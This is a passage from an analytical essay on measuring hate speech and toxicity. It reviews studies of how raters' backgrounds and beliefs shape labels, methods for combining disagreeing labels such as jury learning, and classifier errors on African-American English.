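A concept bottleneck model first scores a text on concepts that people can understand, then predicts the final label from those scores alone. Kennedy and colleagues built a classifier that they describe as this type in the revised version of *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*. It predicted the answers to the ten questions and calculated a comment's hatefulness from them. Its results correlated at 0.84 with the scores based on human answers. A model that predicted the score directly did equally well, so predicting the answers first caused little or no loss of accuracy.

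Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, used adjectives as the concepts. Social scientists compiled the list, starting from words and definitions in earlier research on hate speech and counter-speech (replies that oppose hate speech). The researchers asked a language model whether each adjective described the text, then scored the adjective by adding up the probabilities of the different spellings of "yes" as the first word of the reply. If "Yes" had a probability of 0.6 and "yes" 0.1, the adjective would score 0.7. A small neural network then weighted the scores to predict the label. A penalty during training discouraged the network from using the same adjective for several labels, so that people could see which few adjectives mattered most.

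The method's average macro-F1 (the F1 for each label, averaged over the labels) was 0.69 across five datasets, and it beat the most recent published results on four of them. The average covers more than hate speech detection, because one of the tasks was to sort counter-speech into seven types. Still, a list of adjectives evidently preserves much of the information a classifier needs.

The adjectives probably aren't neutral, since the researchers wanted them to capture tone, intent and attitude. To score a comment on a word such as "demeaning", a language model would already have to imitate the kind of evaluation that McDowell's outsider couldn't make. If the scores predict "hateful", this shows that some thick words predict others, which both sides in the dispute over separability can accept.

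The Measuring Hate Speech data would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could predict raters' verdicts on hate speech from three neutral features alone: the targeted group, the status the writer gives it and any call for violence. They could then add the answers to the thick questions about insult and humiliation. If those answers made the predictions much better, the three neutral features would be missing something, though a fourth neutral feature might capture it.

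## How raters' identity, beliefs and country affect their labels

The Measuring Hate Speech project gave each rater a severity score, but its model doesn't explain why some raters are more severe than others. Other researchers have looked for the explanation in raters' backgrounds, but they often conflate group membership, beliefs and experience as a target of abuse. Group membership doesn't determine the other two, since a gay man may think newspapers should print almost anything, and someone who belongs to no minority may have received threats for a year.

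### A large American survey

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, had 17,280 Americans rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan in sets of 20. The researchers collected five ratings for each of 107,620 comments, many of which they chose because people were likely to dispute them. All five raters gave the same rating to only 15% of the comments.

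The researchers then estimated how each trait of a rater changed the odds of calling a random comment at least "moderately toxic", holding the other traits constant. The last column of the table converts these odds into percentages, using a made-up baseline in which the comparison group calls 30% of comments toxic.

| Kind of trait | Rater | Compared with | Odds ratio | Share called toxic, if the comparison group's is 30% |
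|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 41% |
| Group | Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 | 33% |
| Group | Woman | Man | 0.95 (not significant) | 29% |
| Belief | Religion is very important | Religion is not important | 1.84 | 44% |
| Belief | Conservative | Liberal | 1.02 (not significant) | 30% |
| Experience | Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 | 39% |
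| Experience | Has seen others targeted | Has not | 0.78 | 25% |

How important people considered religion had the largest effect in the table. Kumar and colleagues list religion among the demographic traits, but its importance to someone is closer to a belief. People who had seen others abused called fewer comments toxic, perhaps because they were used to worse.

LGBTQ+ raters called more comments toxic even after the model controlled for whether they had been targets, which suggests that group and experience both matter. But the survey recorded experience only as yes or no, so someone insulted once and someone insulted for ten years would give the same answer. Some of the apparent group effect could therefore still come from experience. Participants also rated the comments before answering the questions about experience, which Kumar and colleagues note may have influenced their answers.

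### Beliefs and the kind of comment

Conservatives and liberals differed surprisingly little in this survey. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) suggest an explanation in *Annotators with Attitudes*, which looks at different kinds of post separately. They asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five contained swear words that didn't refer to any group, and five were in African-American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary that many Black Americans speak. Participants then answered questions about their beliefs. The table shows how strongly those beliefs correlated with ratings of offensiveness.

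| Rater's belief | Anti-Black posts | Posts in African-American English | Posts with swear words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs (denying racial inequality, resenting minorities) | −0.51 | not significant | not significant |
| Offensive speech should be free | −0.39 | not significant | not significant |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | not significant | 0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.21 | not significant | 0.25 |
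| There is one correct English | −0.15 | not significant | 0.11 |

Conservatives found the anti-Black posts less offensive than liberals did, and the swearing more offensive. These tendencies would partly cancel out in a mixed collection of comments, which may be why the larger survey found almost no difference. The reversal also means that the raters differ in more than their overall strictness.

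Beliefs were much more closely related to the ratings than race was. Raters who scored higher on the scale of racist beliefs tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, which accounts for about 32% of the variation between raters. Black raters found these posts slightly more offensive than white raters did, at 3.85 against 3.59 out of 5. This difference of 0.30 standard deviations is equivalent to a correlation of at most 0.15, or about 2% of the variation. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how racist they found the posts.

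Raters' racist beliefs do affect their labels, but the correlation may be high partly because the scale measuring those beliefs contains claims similar to those in the posts. One post, for example, plays down anti-Black racism by comparing it with how people once treated Italians. Someone who denies that racial inequality exists already agrees with much of this post, so it is unsurprising that they don't call it racist.

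A second study had 173 people rate 571 posts, six people to a post, and found similar links for anti-Black posts. Conservatives also rated posts in African-American English as more offensive and more racist. But some of these posts contained swear words, so the raters may have objected to the swearing. In the first study, where the dialect posts contained no swear words, politics had no significant link with how offensive people found those posts. Neither study found that white and Black raters differed in how they rated the dialect posts.

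### Raters from the group under discussion

A newspaper might recruit gay raters to catch insults to gay people that others miss. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea with three pools of Americans aged 18 to 35: African Americans, LGBTQ people and a control pool of people who were neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 news comments. The researchers chose a third of the comments because they mentioned African Americans and another third because they mentioned LGBTQ people.

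The differences were small. The LGBTQ pool's odds of rating a comment as more toxic were 1.04 times those of the control pool, and the African American pool's odds didn't differ significantly from the control pool's. The largest gap was for threats, where the odds were 1.22 times the control pool's for the LGBTQ pool and 1.40 times for the African American pool. The African American pool was slightly less likely than the control pool to call a comment insulting.

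LGBTQ raters stood out much less here than in the survey by Kumar and colleagues, where the ratio was 1.64, and the reason isn't obvious. Goyal's raters may have learnt a common standard, because they worked from written definitions and had to pass a screening test that explained the right answer whenever they got one wrong. The comparison also seems to have covered all the comments, and LGBTQ raters have no special stake in comments about African Americans or in ones that mention neither group.

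On about 12% of comments, the average rating from the African American or LGBTQ pool differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. The differences were about equally common in each direction, so they nearly cancel out in an overall average. An outsider may miss an insult that a member of the group recognises, or mistake friendly talk within the group for abuse. Some of the 12% must be due to chance, since two sets of five raters from the same pool would sometimes differ by a full point.

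Goyal and colleagues also report that 71% of the comments with large differences mentioned identities, compared with about half of those with no difference. They take this as support for using raters from the groups concerned. But they had picked two thirds of all the comments for mentioning one of the two groups, so 71% is only slightly higher than expected.

### More raters and more countries

Five raters give only a rough idea of what a population thinks. If half of the population would call a comment toxic, the share of five randomly chosen raters who call it toxic has a standard error of 22 percentage points. With 104 raters, the standard error falls to 5 points.

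*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) has ratings from 104 Americans, after excluding careless raters, who all judged the same 350 conversations between a person and a chatbot. They rated whether the chatbot's last reply was safe, which covers more than toxicity, since misinformation and political endorsements also counted as unsafe. Even with 104 raters, the ethnic groups were small. There were 23 Black and 25 white raters, so the share of either group calling a given reply unsafe has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Averaging over more conversations gives steadier estimates, but they still describe only about two dozen people in each group.

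Aroyo and colleagues also asked the company's safety experts, who write guidelines for raters, to label the conversations in this dataset. The experts' label differed from the majority's on 34% of the conversations, and in most of these cases the experts chose "unsafe" and the majority "safe". This clear difference had little to do with demographics, so professional training or knowledge of the company's concerns may also affect labels.

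Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) compared offensiveness ratings across 21 countries in *D3CODE*. They asked 4,309 people, all of whom said they were fluent in English, to rate 40 English comments each. At least three people from each of eight world regions rated every comment. The raters also completed a questionnaire about moral values such as care, loyalty, purity and respect for authority. Davani and colleagues report substantial differences between regions, with the labels from China, Brazil and Egypt standing out, and conclude that individual moral values shape these differences.

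The study improves on most others by measuring values directly instead of inferring them from nationality. But people in different countries also fill in surveys differently. Raters could say that they didn't understand a comment, and those in North America, Oceania and Western Europe did so about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and in the region that includes China. Some people were probably more willing than others to admit confusion, since it seems unlikely that Americans understood the English comments worst.

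The questionnaire has a similar problem. When Davani and colleagues sorted raters into six clusters by their moral values, one cluster contained the raters who agreed most with all the values. These people may hold strong moral views, or they may tend to agree with any survey statement. If such people also tend to choose high numbers on scales, they would appear both more moral and more easily offended.

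### Group averages and individual raters

A difference between the averages of two groups may reveal little about any one member. Suppose that 100 cyclists and 100 non-cyclists rate the remark that cyclists are parasites, and that 70 of the cyclists and 55 of the others call it toxic. The odds ratio is

(70/30) / (55/45) = 1.9,

which is larger than any in the table from the American survey. But suppose one has to guess each person's label. Without knowing who cycles, the best guess is "toxic" for everyone, which is right for 125 of the 200 people, or 62.5%. Knowing who cycles doesn't help, because "toxic" is still the best guess for both groups.

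The ecological fallacy is the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether it matters for toxicity labels. They trained a model with a separate output layer for each of 5,002 raters from the American survey, so that it learnt how each person rated comments. They then added layers shared by people of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a check, they also trained versions with people assigned to the groups at random.

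The real groups didn't help. For women's labels, the macro-F1 was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with the real ones and 62.4 with random ones. For men's labels, it was 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. No group's differences were statistically significant. However, the model already had examples of how each person rated comments, and knowing someone's age may add little once you have twenty of their labels.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) also tested predictions for raters whose labels were not in the training data. They trained the language model Llama 3 on five datasets, including ratings of offensiveness and the chatbot conversations from DICES. Some versions were given only the text, while others were also given the rater's demographic details (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, or both. For raters in the training data, demographic details improved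 predictions somewhat, but the identification number improved them far more, and using both was not substantially better than using the number alone. For new raters, demographic details brought almost no improvement.

The demographic details had helped with known raters largely because they identified individual people. In the offensiveness data, for instance, only one rater was a Black man in his sixties with a college degree, so the model could learn his habits from that description. Seventeen raters were white women in their fifties with college degrees, so that description helped little. The model improved most for raters with a unique combination of details and showed no consistent improvement for those with common combinations.

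According to the 2025 study, however, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein found in 2023 that demographic details improved predictions of individual ratings, while raters' identification numbers made them worse. Orlikowski's two studies also left out politics, religion and experience of abuse, so they are evidence against using age, gender, race and education as predictors, but not values. The 2025 study mentions work on sexism by Jiang and colleagues in which raters' attitudes to the subject mattered more than their demographics, as they did for the anti-Black posts.

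The cyclist example also shows how these results can be consistent with real differences between groups. A test that counts right and wrong guesses would find no benefit in knowing who cycles, even though the groups differ by 15 points. The newspaper should still care about the difference, because the make-up of a panel can change the dataset. The probability that a majority calls the remark toxic is 78% for a panel of three cyclists and 57% for a panel of three non-cyclists.

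### Whose ratings models resemble

A model trained on raters' labels may end up closer to some people's judgements than to others'. Kumar and colleagues found that when Perspective scored comments as 90% likely to be toxic, only half of their participants agreed. Sap and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with their participants' ratings of the 571 posts. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. For posts in African-American English, the scores matched women's racism ratings better than men's, and matched the ratings of people who believed in one correct English better than those of people who didn't.

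Sap and colleagues call this a pilot study, and the result for anti-Black posts just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). That result could also be a statistical artifact. If people with few racist beliefs gave nearly all the anti-Black posts high ratings, those ratings would vary little, and scores that vary little tend to correlate weakly with anything. Even if the resemblance is real, outsiders can't trace it to the people who labelled the training data, because Jigsaw never documented who they were, as Hartmann and colleagues point out.

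Newer language models can rate a comment without being trained on a particular set of raters, but their ratings may still match some people's more closely than others'. The 2025 study by Orlikowski and colleagues cites a 2023 paper by Sun, Pei, Choi and Jurgens that reported gender and racial biases in how such models handle subjective tasks. Asking a model to answer as, say, a Black woman of 40 may not correct for this. When Orlikowski and colleagues tried this with a version of Llama 3 that they hadn't trained on raters' labels, the descriptions had inconsistent effects, and the model predicted individual ratings poorly. They also cite a finding by Santurkar and colleagues that chatbots given such a description put most of their probability on a single answer, although real members of a group disagree with one another.

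*SimBench* (2025), a set of tests of how well language models simulate people's answers, includes a test based on 990 chatbot conversations from DICES. The test has ratings from 173 people in the United States and India, along with each person's country, age, gender and education. Researchers could compare the probability a model assigns to the answer "unsafe" with the share of each group that gave this answer.

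Comparing a model with different groups of raters would require looking at both how often it labels conversations unsafe and how it ranks them by severity. A model could label conversations unsafe about as often as American raters do, yet agree more with Indian raters about which ones are worse. Moving the model's threshold easily changes how often it applies the label, but not how it ranks conversations. The ranking is probably the better sign that a model's judgments resemble those of a particular group.

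### One concept or several

When a conservative and a liberal label the same post differently, they may share a concept but apply it according to different values, as Elstein and Hurka's analysis allows. A definition won't resolve that disagreement. They may instead attach different descriptions to the same word, and so use different concepts. The editors could then end the dispute by telling everyone which meaning they had in mind.

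Some evidence suggests that people look for different things. In a pilot study, Kumar and colleagues asked 225 people what they look for when deciding whether a post is "offensive", "hateful" or "toxic", giving each person one of the words. About 60% of those asked about "toxic" mentioned insults or demeaning language and about a third mentioned attacks on identity, but around 10% mentioned comments that were off-topic or not constructive, which nobody mentioned for "hateful". In the main survey, even when all five raters called a comment toxic, they gave the same reasons, chosen from categories such as "insult" and "threat", only 0.4% of the time.

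This is weaker evidence than it may seem that raters have different concepts. Raters could tick several categories, so two people who both saw an insult would not match if only one also ticked "profanity". A single concept can also cover several kinds of fault, as "unhealthy" covers both smoking and sleeping badly.

In the study with 15 posts, people with more racist beliefs were slightly more likely to rate posts in African-American English as racist, although the posts expressed no prejudice against Black people. Sap and colleagues suggest that some of these raters may count any mention of race as racist, and may have associated the dialect with Black speakers. If so, they mean something different by "racist" than someone who takes racism to involve contempt or unfair treatment. But the correlation was only 0.09, so this can't be true of many raters.

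Giving raters a shared definition would help show whether regional differences in their labels come from using a term differently or from clashing values. Davani and colleagues showed half their participants a definition of "extremely offensive" language and let the other half use their own. If regional differences were much smaller among those who saw the definition, raters in different regions had probably been using the term differently. If the differences stayed the same, clashing values would more likely be the cause. The test isn't perfect, because the definition relies on "rude" and "vulgar", which raters may also understand differently.

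A better test would ask about the post without using the word "racist". Researchers could ask a conservative and a liberal whether the post about Italians says that Black people exaggerate racism, whether it shows contempt for Black people, and whether a newspaper should print it. If the two agreed on all three but still disagreed about whether the post was racist, their dispute would probably be about the word. If they agreed on what the post says but not on whether it shows contempt, their dispute would look more like one about values.

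People can agree that a comment is toxic and disagree about removing it. In Kumar's survey, 30% of participants would not have removed any comment from a platform, and a tenth of these had rated at least one comment "extremely toxic". They may have accepted that such a comment gives a platform some reason to act, but thought that free speech mattered more. If so, a researcher who used their removal decisions as toxicity labels would mistake their views on free speech for judgments about how toxic the comments were.

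## Combining conflicting labels into training data

When raters disagree about a comment, somebody has to decide what a model should learn from their labels. Suppose ten raters judge the comment "Migrants get the council flats and the rest of us get the waiting list." Seven raters born in the country say it isn't offensive, and three migrants say it is. The table shows what several methods would produce from these labels, assuming that the models learn perfectly and that other migrants and non-migrants would vote as these ten did.

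| Method | What the model learns from | Result for this comment |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | One label | Not offensive |
| Soft label | The share of raters who objected | 0.3 |
| Rater model | Ten labels, each linked to a rater | Not offensive, by seven predicted votes to three |
| Jury learning, with 3 migrants among 12 jurors | Ten labels, each linked to a rater and the rater's background | Not offensive |
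| Jury learning, with 7 migrants among 12 jurors | The same | Offensive |

### Majority votes and soft labels

Under a majority vote, the model learns from the comment as if all ten raters had found it harmless. If the model gives a probability p that the comment is offensive, the usual training penalty is −ln(1 − p), which is lowest when p is 0. With a soft label of 0.3, the penalty becomes

−0.3 ln p − 0.7 ln(1 − p),

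which is lowest when p is 0.3. At a threshold of 0.5 the newspaper would leave the comment up either way, but at 0.25 the model trained on soft labels would flag it. A soft label still says nothing about who objected. It would also be 0.3 if the three objectors were a pensioner, a student and a bus driver with nothing in common.

Majority votes can also make a dataset inconsistent. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out in *Dealing with Disagreements* that two sentences containing the same phrase may get opposite labels because they went to different raters. Most datasets have only a few raters per comment, so this could happen often. If the newspaper sent the comment about council flats to three of the ten raters, chosen at random, at least two would be migrants 18% of the time. Among a hundred nearly identical comments, about 18 would then be labelled offensive, and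 nothing in the wording would predict which ones.

### A model of every rater

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues avoid this by postponing the vote. Their model has a shared part, which converts a comment into a list of numbers, and a separate output for each rater. If a rater labelled a comment, training adjusts her output towards her label. For a new comment, the model predicts each rater's label, even for raters who have labelled nothing like it, and then takes a majority vote of the predictions. The Rasch model corrects only for a rater's overall severity, whereas a separate output can capture that a rater tolerates swearing but not remarks about migrants.

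They tested the method on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen raters had labelled the posts for hate speech, with about three raters per post. The table shows how well three kinds of model predicted the majority label.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 49.5% | 68.8% | 57.3 |
| Shared model with an output for each rater | 59.0% | 60.0% | 59.5 |
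| Eighteen separate models, one per rater | 64.0% | 46.1% | 53.5 |

The shared model had the highest F1, but it missed more hate speech than the model trained on majority labels. A newspaper that worries more about abuse than about wrongful deletions might prefer the majority-label model. On a second dataset, labelled for six emotions, the shared model did better on only two of them, and the ranges of scores largely overlapped.

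The better reason to model each rater is that the predictions show where people are likely to disagree. Multiplying the shares of predicted votes on each side gives a measure of disagreement, which is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the comment about council flats, out of a maximum of 0.25. On the Gab posts, this measure tracked real disagreement better than standard estimates of a model's uncertainty. It averaged 0.049 when the model matched the majority and 0.170 when it didn't, so a newspaper could send comments with high values to a human moderator.

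But the measure depends on the model's output for every rater in the pool. If only five of the newspaper's 100 raters were migrants, and they alone objected, the measure would be 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05. That is about as low as it is for comments the model usually gets right.

One can also model groups of raters. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters raters who tend to agree, and reports better results than majority voting or a separate model for each rater. A migrant and a lifelong local can share a cluster if they judge comments similarly, so nobody has to assume that migrants think alike.

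### Choosing a jury

In all these methods, the result depends on who happened to label the data. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the classifier's operator choose whose judgments count. The operator specifies a jury, usually of twelve, by assigning each seat characteristics recorded in the dataset, such as "woman" or "conservative". The program draws raters who fit the seats, predicts how each would rate the comment and combines the predictions into a verdict. It repeats this with 100 different juries and returns the median verdict.

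If every migrant objected to the comment and nobody else did, the verdict would depend only on whether migrants held more than six seats. Real groups are more divided. If 80% of migrants and 20% of other people objected, a jury with seven migrants would find the comment offensive only about 54% of the time. The program reports such splits and can also search for the smallest change in seats that would reverse the verdict.

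The program predicts ratings using a technique from film recommendation systems. Gordon and colleagues trained it on the ratings, from 0 to 4, that Kumar and colleagues had collected. On new comments, its predictions were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a conventional model that makes the same prediction for everyone. A version that used raters' groups but not their individual identities was off by 0.81, so individual habits mattered more than group membership, much as Orlikowski and colleagues found. The conventional model was especially bad at predicting Black raters' answers, with an average error of 1.12 points, while the jury model's error for them was 0.65.

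Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries, and analysed 16 of them. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as juries matching the pool of raters would have had, and their verdicts differed from the conventional model's on 13.6% of comments. The moderators' choices may not explain all of this difference. The two programs also work differently, so even a jury that mirrored the original raters would probably have reversed some decisions. Comparing two juries within the same program would show more clearly how much their composition matters.

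The rule for combining jurors' answers also matters, because it can let a few strong objections outweigh a majority, whether or not the operator intends this. In this study, a comment counted as toxic if its average rating was at least 1, or "slightly toxic". Three jurors who rated a comment 4 could therefore outweigh nine who rated it 0, since 3 × 4 / 12 = 1.

### Accuracy when every rater counts

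Researchers usually measure accuracy against majority labels as well. A model that called the comment about council flats "not offensive" would get full credit, although three of the ten raters disagreed. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) calculated how well a classifier could do if it had to agree with individual raters.

They didn't want to count slips as opinions, so they tried to estimate each rater's "primary label", the one she would give most often if she could judge the comment many times without remembering her earlier answers. If p is the probability that a label differs from the rater's primary label, then the probability that she contradicts herself when asked twice is

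r = 2p(1 − p).

Researchers can observe r by repeating questions, and then work out p. For Jigsaw's toxicity data, Gordon and colleagues put p at about 0.12 on average, which means that raters would contradict themselves about 21% of the time. If a share s of raters object to a comment, the estimated share whose primary label is an objection is

(s − p) / (1 − 2p).

For the comment about council flats, this is (0.3 − 0.12) / (1 − 0.24) = 0.24, so a classifier that left the comment up would match the settled view of 76% of people.

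This correction does not account for who objected. If three raters had objected at random, the chance that they would be exactly the three migrants would have been 1 in 120. The migrants' labels are therefore probably not slips, and 0.24 probably understates the share of people who have a settled objection.

Using raters' primary labels instead of majority labels greatly lowered measured accuracy. The usual measure for Jigsaw's data is ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Models had reached 0.95 against the majority labels, but even a program that predicted every majority label correctly would score only 0.73 against raters' primary labels.

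An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose seven out of ten raters call each of 100 comments toxic, and one out of ten calls each of another 900 toxic. The raters give 700 toxic labels to the first group and 900 to the second. A program that always predicts the majority label flags only the first group, so it misses the 900 toxic labels from raters who were outvoted. It matches 44% of all the toxic labels and 96% of the non-toxic ones. For a program that answers only yes or no, ROC AUC is the average of these two figures, which is 0.70.

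The 0.73 is a limit for programs that give yes-or-no answers. A program that reported the share of people who object could rank comments more finely and might score higher. Gordon and colleagues chose the stricter test because a website has to either delete a comment or leave it up. The fall from 0.95 to 0.73 therefore reflects how poorly a single decision can suit a divided audience, and doesn't mean that the models were worse at predicting the majority than people thought.

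### The Learning with Disagreements contest

Since 2021, researchers have run a contest for models that learn from disagreement among raters. The 2023 edition included hate speech, misogyny and offensive language. The 2025 edition, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another, so its results are only indirect evidence about moderation. Its fifteen teams predicted the distribution of raters' answers, each rater's own label, or both.

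The irony task was the most similar to moderation. Raters judged whether replies on Twitter or Reddit, each in one of nine languages, were ironic. The first row below shows the contest's distance measure converted to percentage points.

| Task | Best system | Always giving the most common answer | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the share who found a reply ironic | 21 points | 26 points | 34 points |
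| Wrong predictions of individual raters' labels | 28.9% | 31.6% | 49.9% |

A baseline that ignored both the reply and the rater predicted individual labels nearly as well as the best system, and only the winning team did significantly better than the baseline. Systems did far better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. The best error rate on that task was 12%, compared with 35% for always giving the most common answer. But the same four people had labelled that entire dataset and written explanations for their labels, and the best systems used those explanations. A newspaper's moderation program has no such explanations for a new comment.

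The contest's winning system improved a great deal when it was given examples of a rater's earlier labels, but hardly improved when it was given demographic details. Another team found that nationality and ethnicity improved its smaller model. Every rater in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the contest doesn't show how well these methods predict the labels of new raters. That would matter to a newspaper, since few of its readers will ever label comments for it.

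### What a toxicity score means

People often read a classifier's score as a measure of disagreement. Jigsaw encouraged this reading by presenting Perspective's score as the likelihood that someone would find a comment toxic. In an example from its documentation, a score of 0.8 meant that eight out of ten people would find the comment toxic.

A score could stand for at least three things: how many people would object, how bad the comment is, or how likely it is to have the label "toxic". These can differ for the same comment. Everybody might agree that "Do try to keep up, dear" is slightly rude, while only a third of readers might recognise a serious threat written in slang. For the comment about council flats, the share who object is 0.3, but the probability that its majority label is "offensive" is 0, because the raters have already voted.

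Perspective's score was closest to the likelihood that a comment would be labelled toxic, but only for the set of comments Jigsaw had normalised it against, half of which were toxic. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the score didn't measure severity, so a comment that scored 0.9 wasn't necessarily worse than one that scored 0.7.

A soft-label model comes closer to what was described in Jigsaw's documentation, because its output estimates a share of raters. The newspaper still needs to know who those raters are. "Thirty per cent of our raters would object, and 3% of them are migrants" is more informative than 0.3. A jury model's output can take roughly this form, though the model predicts the jurors' opinions without consulting them.

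### Whether every label deserves to count

Researchers who want to keep disagreement in the data often call themselves perspectivists. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Federico Cabitza, Andrea Campagner and Valerio Basile (2023) argue that developers should not assume a combined label is the correct one, and should preserve different opinions throughout a model's development. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues likewise think that subjective tasks often have no single right answer.

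Disagreement alone doesn't show this. On Elstein and Hurka's analysis, two people can share the concept of a just distribution, disagree about whether equal shares are just, and not both be right. But perspectivists can justify keeping the outvoted labels with a weaker claim, that nobody has a method for finding the right label that all sides accept. Counting the votes of ten crowdworkers isn't such a method.

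In *Subjective Isms?* (2024), Amanda Cercas Curry, Gavin Abercrombie and Zeerak Talat object that perspectivism treats every position on racism or sexism as equally valid. They think it suits subjective tasks, such as judging sentiment, but that researchers have wrongly extended it to hate speech by confusing hate with offence. If "offensive" means only that people were offended, the ten labels fully answer the question, since three annotators were offended and seven weren't. If the question is whether the remark is hateful, the seven may have failed to notice its contempt for migrants, or they may share it. On this view, hate isn't a matter of taste, and treating it as one lets annotators' prejudices help decide the label.

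The objection seems right about treating all labels as equally correct, but it is a weaker argument against keeping them all. A majority vote also counts prejudiced labels, and they can be the majority. Suppose four of the seven raters excused the remark because they dislike migrants. Under majority voting their labels decide the result, and nobody can later tell that they did. If the newspaper has kept the individual labels, it can at least look for raters who excuse every remark about migrants and leave them off the jury.

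However, it would need some standard for doing this. Gordon and colleagues admit that an operator who chooses racist jurors will get a racist model. To exclude such jurors, the operator has to recognise them. The obvious evidence is that they approve of racist comments, so she has to be able to identify those comments without the jurors' help. Cercas Curry and colleagues want researchers to base their work on theories of hate. This would supply a standard, but the theorists disagree, for instance about whether a remark about white men can be hate speech.

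### Making the measure with the people concerned

In *Democratising Measurement*, Anna Alexandrova and Mark Fabian (2022) consider who should make the value judgements when scientists measure something described by a thick concept, using wellbeing as their example. They think the responsible course, especially in public policy, is a legitimate political process that includes everyone with a stake in the research, rather than scientists redefining the word as a technical term or settling the values among themselves. They tried this approach, which they call coproduction, by developing a concept of thriving with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity.

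A newspaper could do something similar before it hired any raters, by having readers help the editors write the definition. Readers would then have more influence than jurors, who can only vote on comments under a definition somebody else has chosen. They could also discuss the definition with each other, whereas members of a simulated jury never talk, so a migrant can't explain to the others why the remark about council flats hurts.

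Deciding which readers to invite is harder. Migrants have an obvious claim, but so do people on the waiting list, whose comments the newspaper might delete. People who help to measure their own wellbeing presumably all want a measure that reflects how their lives are going, whereas here some participants would want protection from what others want to say. Inviting mainly migrants would treat the remark as an attack on them, while inviting mainly people on the waiting list would treat it as a complaint about housing. But the participants would be there partly to decide whether it is an attack, a complaint or both.

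The moderators who designed juries mostly did not address this difficulty. Ten of the 16 gave priority to the groups that the sample comments targeted, so they had already decided whom the comments were aimed at. Gordon and colleagues also suggest changing the jury automatically, for example by giving six seats to women whenever a post contains the hashtag #metoo. A similar rule for the word "migrants" would give migrants seats for any comment containing it, even one that thanked them for driving the buses.

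Members of the group a comment is about may disagree with each other, even when everyone agrees which group that is. The migrants who volunteer for a newspaper's panel may be more political than those who read the comments on the way to work, and some may be on the waiting list themselves. Gordon and colleagues propose that organisations publish the make-up of their juries so that users can challenge it, much as American lawyers can contest the removal of a juror. They also warn that a company might use its jury to avoid taking a position, and insist that the company remains responsible for what its classifier does.

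## Errors of trained models on dialect, reclaimed slurs and quoted abuse

Keeping every rater's label doesn't add information that none of the raters had. The people who labelled most of these datasets saw only the text of a comment, not who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what. Models trained on their labels often misclassify comments by the people moderation is supposed to protect.

### African-American English in the labels and the models

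Perspective once gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. Speakers of African-American English understand the second sentence as harmless. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) looked for the same pattern in two large sets of tweets, one by Davidson and colleagues (2017) and the other by Founta and colleagues. The researchers estimated each tweet's dialect with a program that had learnt from 60 million tweets and census data which words are typical of Black and white neighbourhoods.

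The more a tweet's wording resembled African-American English, the more often raters called it offensive (a correlation of 0.42 in Davidson's data) or abusive (0.35 in Founta's). Davidson's "hate speech" label had almost no correlation with the dialect (−0.06), so these raters seem to have associated the dialect with rudeness more than with hatred. Most of the correlations held when the researchers left out the tweets containing any given word, so single words explained little of the pattern.

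They then trained a model on each dataset and counted its errors on tweets left out of its training data. "White-aligned" English here means wording typical of white neighbourhoods.

| Training data | Error | African-American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Wrongly labelled offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson | Wrongly labelled harmless | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Founta | Wrongly labelled abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
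| Founta | Wrongly labelled harmless (includes missed spam) | 4.2% | 30.5% |

These are errors by the raters' own labels. The first model labeled as offensive nearly half of the African-American English tweets that the raters had not.

The model's overall accuracy hid this problem, because it was higher on tweets in African-American English (94.3%) than on the others (87.5%). The model misclassified at least 46.3% of the dialect tweets that raters hadn't called offensive, but its errors came to only 5.7% of all the dialect tweets. The 46.3% must therefore come from a small share of the dialect tweets, at most 5.7/46.3, or 12%. The other 88% or more were labeled "offensive", so a model could do well by flagging nearly everything in the dialect.

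Most comments under a newspaper article are harmless, so there the same error rates would do more damage. Suppose that readers post 1,000 comments in each variety, that 100 of each are toxic, and that the model catches 90 of those 100 in both. It would also flag 46.3% of the 900 acceptable comments in African-American English, which is 417, and 9.0% of the 900 others, which is 81. The chance that a flagged comment really is toxic would be

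90 / (90 + 417) = 18%

in African-American English, and

90 / (90 + 81) = 53%

in white-aligned English. A moderator who deleted everything the program flagged would delete more than four acceptable comments for each toxic one in the dialect.

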